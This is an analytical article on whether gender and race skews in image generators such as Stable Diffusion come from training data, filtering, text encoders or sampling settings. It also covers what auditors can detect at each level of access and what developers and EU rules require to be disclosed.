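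Among people who looked younger than 20, pictures of girls and women passed the filter more often than pictures of boys and men, but among older people they passed less often. A dataset filtered this way would tend to contain fewer older women, which could affect the images generated from prompts for senior jobs more than the overall share of women suggests.

Faces that the second method labelled Black passed the filter most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian faces, so the filter didn't simply favour the largest racial group. Language made a larger difference. English captions made up 35.5% of the raw data and passed 48% of the time, so they would form about 57% of the filtered set. Captions with LGBTQ+ terms passed less often than those with other identity terms.

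Captions with the word "woman" or "women" passed the filter 61% of the time, twice the average for all pairs. An auditor who looked only at that word would not have suspected that the filter was removing women's faces more often than men's. OpenAI could have missed changes in the same way when it used caption counts.

The result most relevant to occupational prompts is that captions containing "career" or "technology" passed the filter more often when they also mentioned men than when they mentioned women. The reverse was true for "queen" and "girl". The researchers picked out the words with the largest differences, some of which could be due to chance. They also warn that some websites have more carefully written captions than others, so CLIP may not be reacting to gender itself.

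Filtering with CLIP could still create a gender gap for a job if CLIP scores one gender slightly higher, and a stricter filter would widen that gap. Suppose the scores of pictures captioned "engineer" follow a normal distribution, and the average for women is a quarter of a standard deviation below the average for men. If 30% of the men pass the filter, about 22% of the women do, and a balanced set becomes 42% women. If the cut-off is raised so that only 10% of the men pass, the set becomes 39% women.

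There is also evidence that CLIP filters favor typical pictures. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) reports that, among synthetic pictures of animals and vehicles, those with high CLIP scores were consistently closer to the standard look of their category. If the standard picture of an engineer shows a man, the same tendency would filter out pictures of women. The experiment didn't include pictures of people, so this remains a hypothesis.

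Filtering for beauty can have the opposite effect. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined the program that LAION used to score images for aesthetic quality. They took about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5 and compared the captions of those above and below 6.5. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to score above 6.5, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely.

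Even so, the aesthetic filter may not have helped Stable Diffusion to draw female engineers. CompVis used a threshold of 5 for later versions, not 6.5, and the effect may differ at that threshold. The program also favours art and photography sites, so many of the extra women may appear in portraits rather than at work. A filter can raise the share of women in a dataset while leaving their share among engineers unchanged or lowering it.

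The text encoder's own training data may have been filtered as well. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets, measuring how strongly each model associated groups of people, such as women and men or Black and white Americans, with pleasant or unpleasant things. The choice of dataset predicted these associations better than the model's size or architecture did.

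Models trained on a family of datasets filtered by a neural network scored highest on the researchers' scale of bias, at 0.61 above the reference group, compared with 0.33 for LAION's models and 0.36 for DataComp's. But the datasets differ in more than filtering, and the makers of the reference dataset had replaced people's names with "person", which may have lowered its bias. The tests also count a more positive view of women as a bias, so a higher score doesn't imply that a generator would draw more men.

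### What can an outsider detect?

Suppose women appear in 30% of one web collection's pictures of chief executives, and a filter removes pictures of men and women at equal rates. In another collection, women appear in 40%, but a filter keeps pictures of women 64% as often as pictures of men. Both training sets end up with about 30% women. If the remaining pictures are otherwise alike, models trained on them will behave alike, and testers can't tell which model's data came from the more balanced collection, however many images they generate.

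An outsider may be able to detect that a developer used a strict filter, as users did when Stable Diffusion 2.0 struggled to draw people. An auditor could also check whether women are unusually rare in settings where a filter for sexual content tends to make mistakes, such as beaches and gyms. But women may have been rare in those pictures on the web too, so the auditor would have reason to suspect the filter but couldn't measure its effect this way.

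With open data, researchers can run a published filter on the raw collection and count who gets removed, as the DataComp audit did. To learn how much that changes the pictures, they still have to train one model with the filter and one without. Developers sometimes do this for other reasons. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares small early models trained with and without an additional quality filter. The score for writing text inside pictures fell from 0.5243 to 0.1180 with the filter, so the developers left it out. They measured image quality and how well the models followed prompts, but they could also have checked whether the filter changed who appeared by generating a few thousand more images with the same two models.

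For closed products, outsiders have only the developer's description of the filtering. In its September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI mentions "rigorous filtering" for quality and risk, and safety classifiers that reduce harmful content in the training data. It does not give word counts for the captions before and after filtering, although in 2022 it computed such counts for hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes.

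## How closely do outputs follow training data that can be searched?

Anyone can search the captions that Stable Diffusion was trained on. A researcher can look up "engineer", count the women in the matching pictures and compare the result with the engineers that the model generates. Seshadri and colleagues made this comparison for 62 occupations. At first the model seemed to exaggerate the imbalances in its data considerably, but most of the exaggeration disappeared when they compared the prompts with captions that resembled them. They also found that attorneys changed from mostly men to mostly women when the prompt mentioned work.

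### Counting the same job on both sides

The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which were both trained on the 2.3 billion English image-text pairs in LAION-5B. They generated 500 images per occupation with each of four neutral wordings, or 124,000 images per version. For each occupation, they also searched the training captions for its name and drew 500 matching examples at random. They used CLIP to label gender in both the generated and training images, and kept only images with a single face and a label that CLIP gave at least 90% confidence. In a check of 200 images, CLIP's labels matched the majority judgment of seven people 98% of the time.

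For each occupation and wording, they calculated amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. A is positive when the outputs are further from an even split than the training data. If women make up 30% of an occupation's training images and 20% of its generated images, those shares are 20 and 30 points from an even split, so A is 10 points. A rise from 70% to 80% also gives 10 points, so the formula treats mostly male and mostly female jobs alike.

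Average amplification was 12.57 points for version 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5. Seshadri and colleagues use the example of engineers to explain why these figures are misleading.

| Training captions that mention an engineer | Women in the training images | Women generated | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| Those that state a gender | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Those that don't state a gender | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

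The 25% in the first row is the average of 40% and 10%, so about half of the captions must have stated a gender. The prompt, "a photo of the face of an engineer", doesn't state one. A model that had learned its captions perfectly would therefore match the mix of people in images with similar captions, 10% of whom are women. Pictures captioned "female engineer" mainly affect what it draws when a prompt asks for a female engineer. On this reading, the model copied an imbalance in its training data without exaggerating it, and a count of all the engineers in the data wouldn't show that imbalance.

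Smith and colleagues cite the drop from 25% to 10% as an example of amplification, although Seshadri and colleagues introduced it to show how apparent amplification can vanish. The example is also simpler than the results in the appendix, where women make up 20.6% of the training images of engineers. Depending on the wording, women made up 0% to 2.6% of the engineers generated by version 1.4 and 0% to 10.6% of those generated by version 1.5. If 10% is the right baseline, seven of the eight combinations of version and wording still exaggerated the imbalance, by 7 to 10 points. The example explains the method well, but it is poor evidence that the model doesn't amplify the skew among engineers.

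### Why captions mention the unexpected gender

On average, 59.5% of the captions revealed a gender through a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name. Captions did this more often for the gender that was less common in a job. For mechanics, 68% of the pictures of women had such a caption, compared with 30% of the pictures of men.

The likely reason is that people mention what they think a reader wouldn't assume. Someone who expects mechanics to be men needn't write "male mechanic", but may add "female" when the picture shows a woman. A photo agency also has a commercial reason to add it if its customers search for female mechanics. Across the 62 occupations, the share of captions with female words tended to fall as the share of women in the pictures rose, though the correlation was only moderate (−0.458).

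Excluding captions that state a gender more than halves the measured amplification for mechanics. Women appear in 17.6% of the training images of mechanics, but in only 1.6% of the faces version 1.4 drew when asked for a mechanic, a gap of 16 percentage points. Out of every thousand training images, the exclusion leaves about 56 of the 176 women and 577 of the 824 men. This lowers the share of women in the training images to about 9% and the gap to about 7 points.

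### Matching the captions to the prompts

Captions differ from test prompts in other ways. One training caption describes a smiling young female mechanic inspecting a car part in a repair shop, while the prompt specifies only a photo of a mechanic. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used Sentence-BERT, a program that converts sentences into lists of numbers, to find the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. The average similarity rose from 0.385 to 0.704, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For "president", the selected pictures, like the generated ones, mostly showed national leaders rather than heads of clubs and companies.

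They also tried changing the prompts to fit the captions instead, using each of the original 500 captions per occupation as a prompt to generate ten images. The table gives the averages for version 1.4.

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions that name the job | Four short wordings | 12.57 points |
| The same, without a stated gender | Four short wordings | 8.66 points |
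| The 500 most similar captions | Four short wordings | 6.76 points |
| The most similar, without a stated gender | Four short wordings | 4.35 points |
| Random captions that name the job | The captions themselves | 0.68 points |
| The same, without a stated gender | The captions themselves | 2.05 points |

Better matching removed about two-thirds of the amplification with the same prompts. The remaining amplification varied with the wording, at 1.11 points for the face prompt, 3.06 for people smiling, 4.05 for people at work and 8.72 for portraits. For faces and smiling people, it was small enough to be chance. The portrait prompt had started at 17.57 points, so about half of its amplification remained.

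The figure of 0.68 points understates how far the model's outputs depart from its training data, because most captions state a gender and the model followed those instructions in 98.41% of cases. The 2.05 points for captions without a stated gender are a better guide to the model's defaults, though even these captions can contain hints, such as a beard. An auditor's bare prompt contains fewer hints, so Seshadri and colleagues treat the caption experiment as a lower bound on amplification.

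Matching could also make amplification look smaller than it is. Sentence-BERT was trained on human writing and may associate engineers with men. If it rates captions about male engineers as more similar to the prompt, the matched training images will include fewer women, and Stable Diffusion will seem to have copied an imbalance that the matching created. The researchers did not use CLIP for matching because Stable Diffusion relies on it, but they acknowledge that Sentence-BERT and CLIP may share biases.

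### What the average leaves out

The formula understates the change when the majority gender for a job differs between the training images and the outputs. Women make up 30.2% of the surgeons in the training images, but 82.5% of the surgeons' faces generated by version 1.4. A is only 12.7 points, although the share of women rose by about 52 points. Seshadri and colleagues left such cases out of their averages because a reversal doesn't fit the usual meaning of amplification.

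Judging by the published shares, the researchers excluded 14 of the 62 occupations for the face wording and version 1.4. In those 14, the share of women changed by about 30 percentage points on average between the training images and the outputs, compared with about 12 points in the other 48. The averages therefore omit many of the occupations for which the outputs differed most from the training data. The share of women rose in eight of the 14, including bakers and writers, and fell in six. Among supervisors, it fell from 65.2% to 18.3%. In five occupations (assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor), the majority gender changed with every wording and in both versions, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

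Some of these reversals might disappear with better-matched captions. A search for "writer" may return book covers, interviews and stock photos with quite different proportions of women. But because of the exclusions, 4.35 points is not the typical gap between the model's outputs and its training data.

A also can't show whether a model generates too many images of men overall. Averaged over all 62 occupations, women make up 45% of the training images and 45% of the images version 1.4 generates from the face wording, but only 29% of those it generates from the portrait wording. This general shift towards men raises A in mostly male jobs and lowers it in mostly female ones.

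Repeating the count today would be difficult. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, and Stable Diffusion wasn't trained on the cleaned version LAION released in 2024. LAION also distributes web links instead of pictures, and links stop working. When Girrbach and colleagues downloaded the smaller LAION-400M in September 2022, they recovered 90.7% of its image-text pairs. A new sample of 500 engineers could differ from the old one because of chance, LAION's cleaning or dead links, and a researcher without a copy of the original data would struggle to tell which.

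### The text encoder learned from other pictures

A search of LAION also can't show what the text encoder learned from OpenAI's unreleased data, so Seshadri and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the amplification came from the encoder.

*MoESD* (2024), which proposes a way to reduce gender bias in Stable Diffusion, examines the numbers that the text encoders of two versions of the model produce for different occupations. In both versions, a clear boundary separates stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones, so the separation exists before the model starts to generate an image.

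The encoder's bias might not affect the images, because the rest of the system could be insensitive to it. *LightFair* (2025) adjusts the encoder to reduce its bias and reports that the images became less biased too, so the encoder has some influence on who appears in them. This doesn't prove that the skew began in the encoder, since changing the encoder could also compensate for a skew that the image network had learned from LAION.

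*LightFair* also compares bias scores for the encoded texts and the finished images, and concludes that the encoder introduces bias and the noise-removing network amplifies it. That conclusion is less secure because the scores describe different kinds of data, so a higher score for the images doesn't necessarily mean a larger skew.

The encoder complicates the comparison with LAION. If the pictures of engineers that OpenAI used to train the encoder included fewer women than LAION's, a skew copied from them would look like amplification of the skew in LAION. If the two collections were alike, the copied skew would seem to come from LAION. An experiment could separate these effects by pairing the same image data with encoders trained on different known collections.

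### From 62 jobs to thousands of words

Girrbach and colleagues studied the link between data and models on a much larger scale by labelling the people in LAION-400M. After removing figures too small to judge, they had gender and race labels for about 200 million people in 107.5 million images. About 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women. The rest were unclear or in bounding boxes that contained people of both genders.

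The researchers combined two published lists into 3,710 social categories, including jobs, roles such as "homeowner", and descriptions of appearance. For each category, they found the captions containing the word, kept the pictures that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They dropped words that appeared fewer than 100 times, which left 2,261 categories from the longer list and 356 from the shorter one.

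Next they prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 for "a picture of a" person in each category. They planned for 100 images per category from each model, 742,000 in total. Because they kept only images that showed one person whose gender their software could identify, they generated up to 500 per category to get enough.

The share of women in the training images correlated strongly with the share in the outputs, at 0.80 for both Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A linear fit predicting the outputs from the training data had an R² of 0.64 and 0.63, respectively. This is the best large-scale evidence that Stable Diffusion's gender skews follow its training data. Words that appear with images of women on the web tend to produce images of women, and this holds well beyond the stereotyped jobs that auditors usually test.

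### What an R² of 0.64 does and doesn't mean

R² measures how much better a prediction does than guessing the average every time:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the share of women the model draws for category i, ŷᵢ is the share the line predicts, and ȳ is the average of yᵢ over all categories. An R² of 0.64 means that differences in the training data account for 64% of the variation in outputs across categories.

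Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as predicting 60–70% of gender bias. That doesn't imply that 60–70% of each skew came from the data, as three invented models show.

| Category | Women in the training images | Model that copies | Model that shifts towards men | Model that exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Attorney | 45% | 45% | 25% | 40% |
| Journalist | 55% | 55% | 35% | 60% |
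| Librarian | 70% | 70% | 50% | 90% |

All three models have an R² of exactly 1, because a straight line predicts every output. But only the copying model reproduces the skews in its training data unchanged. The shifting model draws 20 points fewer women in every category, and the exaggerating model doubles every distance from 50%. In both of these models, half of the skew among mechanics was already in the data and half arose later. The shifting model's librarians are balanced even though the librarians in its training images are not.

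Girrbach and colleagues suspect an S-shaped relationship between the gender shares in the training data and those in the outputs, in which the model pushes moderate shares towards all men or all women. However, fitting curved lines instead of straight ones raised R² by only one to three percentage points. The researchers also found many categories with mostly women in the training images but mostly men in the outputs.

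Their count included captions that state a gender, so the captioning habits Seshadri and colleagues found may explain part of these departures. If "female" appears in the captions of many pictures of women in a category, the pictures whose captions omit gender will show a larger share of men than the full set. Repeating the analysis with only captions that omit gender would test this.

An R² of 0.64 also means that predictions for individual categories are typically off by 0.6 times the standard deviation of the outputs. If the share of women in the outputs had a standard deviation of 30 points across categories, the prediction for a single job would typically be off by about 18 points. Using only 100 images per category explains little of that error, since it adds a standard error of at most five points. The training data is still a good guide to which jobs the model will draw as more male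 than others, even though it predicts the share for any one job imprecisely.

The results for race were inconclusive because too few pictures linked the categories to people who weren't white. The classifier labelled about 28% of the figures as white, roughly four times as many as it labelled Black. A word that appeared with 100 people would therefore appear with about seven Black people on average, and with even fewer people from most other groups. The strong result for gender doesn't show whether a generator's racial skews follow its data as closely.

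Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 learned from parts of LAION-5B, but Girrbach and colleagues labelled images from LAION-400M. They expected similar words to appear with similar people in both datasets, which is reasonable because LAION built both from the same web archive. Any mismatch would probably weaken the correlation, so the exact training images might predict the outputs better.

The larger problem is that nobody changed the training data. Even if the whole skew came from the text encoder, Stable Diffusion's outputs would correlate with LAION as long as the web pictures OpenAI used to train that encoder had similar imbalances. Girrbach and colleagues also tested CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, and the data predicted their gender associations about as well as it predicted Stable Diffusion's, with an R² of 0.57 to 0.71 for one model, depending on the test pictures. So an encoder can learn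 these associations as readily as an image generator can. To show that the training pictures of mechanics cause the skew among generated mechanics, researchers would have to change those pictures and retrain the model, as OpenAI did when it compared two versions of GLIDE to test its data filters.

### Does training add a skew of its own?

In smaller experiments, researchers avoid the problem of matching captions by using datasets whose makeup they control or already know. The results suggest that training itself adds little skew in clear-cut attributes such as perceived gender.

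*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is an older kind of generator in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers built three sets of 12,000 faces in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the people looked Black and the rest looked white, and trained a GAN on each. People then labelled 1,000 images from each GAN. For all three, the share of Black faces in the training set fell within the 95% interval around the share in the outputs. The interval extends about three percentage points either way, so the test would have detected a large shift but could have missed a small one.

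Zhang and colleagues tested diffusion models, which make images by removing noise. The models used no text or guidance and learned to make pictures like those in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, or DeepFashion, a set of clothing photographs. The researchers generated 10,000 images from each model and used the same classifier to label the outputs and a held-out part of the original data.

For clear-cut attributes such as "male" and "eyeglasses", the share changed by an average of 0.71 points on CelebA and 0.98 points on DeepFashion. For attributes that vary by degree, such as "smiling" or "young", the averages were 3.25 points on CelebA and 4.73 points on DeepFashion.

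The researchers attribute much of this difference to the classifier's cut-off. Many faces are somewhere between smiling and not smiling, so a slight change in expression moves some of them across the cut-off. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off is in the middle, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation changes the share of faces classified as smiling by about four percentage points. Few faces are near the cut-off between "male" and "not male", so a shift of the same size barely changes the share classified as male. A researcher who found a four-point change in smiling might blame the generator for a difference too small to notice in the pictures.

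A smaller diffusion model changed the shares more than a large one did. So did BigGAN, a GAN whose pictures scored about as well as the large model's on a standard quality measure, which shows that good-looking pictures don't guarantee that a model has kept the proportions in its data.

These results make it unlikely that noise removal necessarily inflates a skew. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out text and guidance to test the image network separately from the other parts of the system that could add a skew. Their models never received a prompt, so they couldn't wrongly link "engineer" to men.

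### Does sampling add a skew of its own?

The settings used to generate images can change a skew considerably without any change to the trained model. Maluleke and colleagues found this with truncation, which makes a GAN's faces look better by keeping them closer to the average face. They tested a model trained on 70,000 faces from the photo site Flickr, about 4% of which looked Black in a labelled sample. Without truncation, 4% of the generated faces also looked Black, but with strong truncation none did. When most of the training faces were Black, truncation increased the share of Black faces instead, so in both cases it increased the majority group's share.

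Guidance does something similar in diffusion models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split a model's total departure from a target into two parts:

total bias = (share with guidance − share at the reference setting) + (share at the reference setting − target)

Part of the difference between a generator's outputs and its training data comes from guidance, and the rest comes from the model. For an ordinary model, the reference setting is a guidance factor of 1, which means no exaggeration. Suppose 75% of the suitable training images of engineers show men. If the model produces 77% men without guidance and 90% with it, its total bias is 15 percentage points, of which 13 come from guidance and two from the model. An auditor who tested only the usual setting would see only the 90% and couldn't separate the two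 parts.

Kim and colleagues also worked out when guidance, which favours pictures that fit the prompt especially well, leaves each group's share unchanged. This happens if pictures of women fit "engineer" just as well as pictures of men do, with the same spread of strong and weak matches. If pictures of men tend to fit better, raising the guidance factor increases men's share.

Their method, StayFair, changes the estimate that the network makes without the prompt. Ordinary guidance makes this estimate from an empty prompt, which StayFair shifts towards "male" or "female" to offset the imbalance. With StayFair, the group shares varied less with the guidance factor in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. Because the method changes only the guidance step, these results show that guidance had been moving the shares. The researchers also found that models that others had adjusted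 to be fair at one setting became less fair at different settings.

Guidance might also explain the amplification that remained among engineers after the captions had been matched. Suppose 10% of the suitable training images show women, so the odds of a man are nine to one, and men outnumber women by 1.2 to one in the data as a whole, as the labels for LAION-400M suggest. In the ideal case, a guidance factor of 2 changes the odds to

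1.2 × (9/1.2)² = 67.5

That would leave about 1.5% women, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated between 0% and 2.6%. This is a rough plausibility check, since real samplers match the arithmetic only loosely.

The number of noise-removing steps also matters. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) trained models on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, where most examples of a digit shared one colour. They also used portraits in which 95% of the young people were women and 95% of the old people were men. The models could produce these typical combinations less often than they appeared in the data when guidance was weak or steps were few, and more often when guidance was strong or steps were many. The digits make this result particularly convincing because a program can measure a background colour without guessing anyone's gender.

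They then asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" with between six and 250 steps. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. Each setting had at least 673 usable images, so chance can't explain the difference. The researchers didn't estimate the share of women among lawyers in the training data, so the test shows that the number of steps changes the skew but can't show which setting comes closest to the data.

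Roos and colleagues suspect that using few steps causes early numerical errors, which push some pictures away from the most common type before later steps correct their quality. They argue that a very large number of steps comes closest to what the model has learned. If so, an audit that uses few steps to save time will understate the learned skew. But when guidance is on, more steps bring the pictures closer to the exaggerated proportions that guidance produces, not to those in the training data.

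An audit at a single setting therefore measures the combined effect of the model and the sampler. Gupta and Brown kept their settings constant, so they could compare versions of Stable Diffusion consistently but couldn't tell how much those settings had added to each skew. Testing more settings takes a lot of computation. Seshadri and colleagues used 62 occupations and four wordings, with 500 images per prompt, and repeating that at five guidance factors would take 620,000 images per model. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes estimating the shares at different settings from a simplified model of how demographic attributes develop during noise removal, instead of generating every image in full.

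### What happens when generated pictures become training data?

Generated images now circulate on the web and can end up in later datasets. If each generation of models exaggerated the skew in its data, the skew could grow with every round. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea by replacing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and finally all of the images in two captioned datasets with images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then training new models on the results.

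In models that match pictures with text, one measure of the gap between women and men shrank as the share of generated pictures grew, while a gap between age groups widened. The researchers found no clear trend in half of the comparisons for these models. They suggest that the original pictures may already have been about as skewed as the generated ones, and that blurry generated faces may have made gender and age harder to learn.

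The experiment doesn't show how a skew would develop as image generators are repeatedly trained on each other's outputs, because none of the retrained models generates images. Chen and colleagues also used the datasets' original captions as prompts. Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification with prompts of that kind, so the new pictures probably had much the same gender balance as the ones they replaced. People who post generated pictures online may have typed something much shorter, such as "an engineer", and for short prompts Stable Diffusion's outputs were considerably more skewed than its training data.

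## What can outputs reveal when the training data is secret?

Two image generators could both draw women in 10% of their pictures of engineers for different reasons. The first reproduces the share in its training data, where 10% of engineers are women. In the second generator's training data, 25% of engineers are women, but a language model adds the word "male" to 60% of requests before they reach the image model. Only the remaining 40% of requests can produce women, and they do so a quarter of the time, so this system also draws 10% women (0.4 × 0.25).

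An auditor who sends "a photo of an engineer" a hundred times can't tell the two apart. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the audit = odds before × P(count | copying)/P(count | rewriting)

Either system has a 13% chance of producing exactly ten women in a hundred pictures, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the count doesn't change the odds. Ten thousand pictures would give a more precise estimate of the 10% rate, but the ratio would still be 1. The count can't separate explanations that predict the same result, but it can rule out some others. For example, a system that copied balanced data would almost never produce only ten women in a hundred pictures.

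### Which further tests could separate the two systems?

If the product returns its rewritten prompts, the auditor can read them. If it doesn't, asking for four pictures per request may help, because a word like "male" added to the prompt then affects all four.

| Women in a set of four | Copying system | Rewriting system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 73% |
| One | 29% | 17% |
| Two or more | 5% | 10% |

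Both systems still draw 10% women overall, but the rewriting system's women are bunched into fewer sets. In 200 requests, the copying system would produce about 58 sets with exactly one woman and the rewriting system about 34, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The test fails if the product rewrites the prompt separately for each picture. It can also give misleading results if the system plans a set as a whole. According to OpenAI, the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can generate several images from a single prompt. Such a system might vary the people within a set or repeat one character throughout.

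Guidance is harder to detect from outside. In the ideal case, a guidance factor of 2 would also reduce the share of women from 25% in the data to 10% in the pictures. Sets of four pictures from this system would look exactly like sets from the copying system. An auditor with the model's weights could turn guidance off and see whether the share of women rose towards 25%, but a user of a closed product usually can't.

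### Which differences can no output test detect?

Some differences in training can't be detected from the generated pictures. A developer might start with web pictures in which 25% of the engineers are women and remove pictures of women until the share is 10%, or keep them all and give the pictures of men three times the weight in training. If the training pictures were otherwise alike, either method could produce the same model as the copying system.

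If two systems are equally likely to produce any given picture for any given prompt, every possible audit result is equally likely from both, so no choice of prompts can distinguish them.

Having the weights doesn't always help either. Suppose 25% of the engineers a model draws are women, and its developer then tunes it on ratings from people who prefer pictures of male engineers, until the share falls to 10%. An auditor couldn't tell from the final weights alone how much of the imbalance came from the tuning, and would also need the version from before it.

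### What does each level of access allow?

In this table, "yes" means an auditor can measure the effect of a source of skew and rule out that source if it has no effect.

| Access | Wording | Rewriting | Output blocking | Sampling settings | Imbalance in the training set | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App only | Yes | Rarely | Large effects only | No | No | No |
| API that returns the rewritten prompt | Yes | Mostly | Large effects only | Rarely | No | No |
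| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open weights and searchable data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only if the unfiltered data is open too |
| Ability to retrain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

App users can vary their wording and log failed requests, but they can't see the steps between the prompt and the image. If the service returns the rewritten prompt, an auditor can see most of the rewriting, though some instructions may be left out. With open weights, the auditor can run the image model outside any product. The results then apply to the model itself, but a company that hosts the same model may still rewrite its users' prompts.

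Searching the training data can only partly establish whether a bias came from it, because captions are hard to match to prompts and the text encoder may have learned from other pictures. Retraining on altered data removes that doubt, but it is by far the most expensive test, and a small model trained for the test may not respond as the full-sized one would.

### How strong is the indirect evidence?

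Auditors of closed products work at the first two levels, so they can only argue indirectly that a skew was inherited. One piece of evidence is that unrelated models agree. Contreras found that 11 of 13 commercial models drew at least 88% men for male-dominated jobs, and Vandewiele and colleagues found that six models drew every nurse as a woman. If eight companies had each independently introduced a skew that was equally likely to favour men or women, all eight would favour men only once in 256 times, so a shared cause is far more likely than coincidence.

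Pictures from the web are the most obvious shared cause, but the models may also use similar text encoders or guidance, and the same classifier usually labels all of their pictures. Companies also train on generated pictures. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI lists synthetic images among the training data and names its own earlier models as a source of synthetic data. GPT-6 Astra produces text, but if image generators also train on one another's output, a skew could spread from one to several. The skew would then be inherited from training data, but not directly from photographs on the web.

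The argument also applies only to prompts where the models agree. It can't explain why Gemini draws mostly women for an unspecified person while GPT Image 1.5 draws mostly men.

Agreement with open data is more specific evidence. The share of women in LAION's pictures predicts much of how Stable Diffusion's gender balance varies from word to word, so an auditor could check whether a closed product follows LAION in the same way. But LAION and the closed products also both follow the workforce. Contreras measured a correlation of 0.87 between the generated images and the US workforce. If LAION's correlation with the workforce were 0.80, the products would correlate with LAION at about 0.70 (0.87 × 0.80) even if the workforce were all they had in common.

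A better test uses jobs for which the gender balance in online pictures differs from that in the workforce. There should be many such jobs, since Guilbeault and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) examined more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film site IMDb and found women more underrepresented in online images than in US census data. If a closed generator's images of these jobs matched the online pictures rather than the workforce, that would be good evidence that it learned from similar pictures. However, search results are only a rough guide to what a crawler collects, because search engines rank the pictures they show.

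Some newer products also complicate testing by searching the web while they generate images. The thinking mode of Images 2.0 can use live web searches, and Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) reports separate results for the model with image search switched on. If an output resembles pictures online, the resemblance may come from a live search rather than the training data. Auditors should turn search off before making such comparisons.

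Developers may also choose their data differently from LAION. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.5 Data Card* describes "special attention" to images of people, including portraits and full-body shots. Some generators also work differently from Stable Diffusion. OpenAI (2025) described 4o image generation as an autoregressive model, which builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. Results on how noise removal changes a skew may not apply to this model.

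Details typical of stock photography, such as a spotless hard hat and a smile at the camera, are more direct evidence about the training pictures. A garbled watermark would be stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to produce one without having seen watermarked pictures. But it would show only that the training set contained some stock photographs, not how many of the engineers in them were women or whether those photographs had more influence than news pictures and company websites. The polished look is weaker evidence, because it could also come from guidance, which favours typical pictures, or from a developer tuning the model on attractive ones.

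This evidence makes it likely that closed models inherit a good part of their skew in strongly stereotyped jobs. It doesn't show how large that part is, and it is much weaker for jobs such as attorney, where the result changes with the wording.

### What do developers publish?

OpenAI's 2026 cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 lack the figures on gender and race that it published in March 2025. The card for Images 2.0 has no section on training data, and the card for Images 2.5 has only a short, general one.

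OpenAI says it filters the training data to reduce personal information, but it doesn't specify whether the filter deletes only the names in captions or the pictures too. This matters because Seshadri and colleagues found that captions often reveal gender through a first name. If the filter deletes only the names, some captions that used to signal a woman would become neutral, and more pictures of women would carry the plain caption "engineer". If it deletes the pictures too, the effect could be the opposite.

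Images 2.6 followed in November. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page describes that model's card as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. The description doesn't mention training data or who appears in the pictures.

Google's model cards are no more helpful. For training data, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, which the image generator is based on. The February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image likewise refers them to Gemini 3 Flash. Both report human ratings of image quality, text rendering and editing, but no figures on gender or race. They also list dataset filtering, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and product-level safety filters as ways Google reduces risk. Each of these steps could change who appears in the images, but Google reports no measurement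 of whether any of them does.

### What does the European Union require?

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary. One stated aim is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data, so that they can respect the right to non-discrimination.

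The form is too coarse for that. For images, the provider ticks one of three sizes: under a million, a million to a billion, or over a billion. The provider must name the large public datasets and describe the other sources, but doesn't have to disclose the exact mix. Two fields cover demographic characteristics, without requiring percentages. One is for the overall data, where such information is "readily available", relevant and practicable. The other requires a description of crawled content, including its demographic characteristics.

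Even the percentage of men in the whole dataset would be a poor guide to the percentage among engineers. In LAION-400M, men outnumber women by only about 1.2 to one, but roughly four out of five engineers in Stable Diffusion's training pictures are men.

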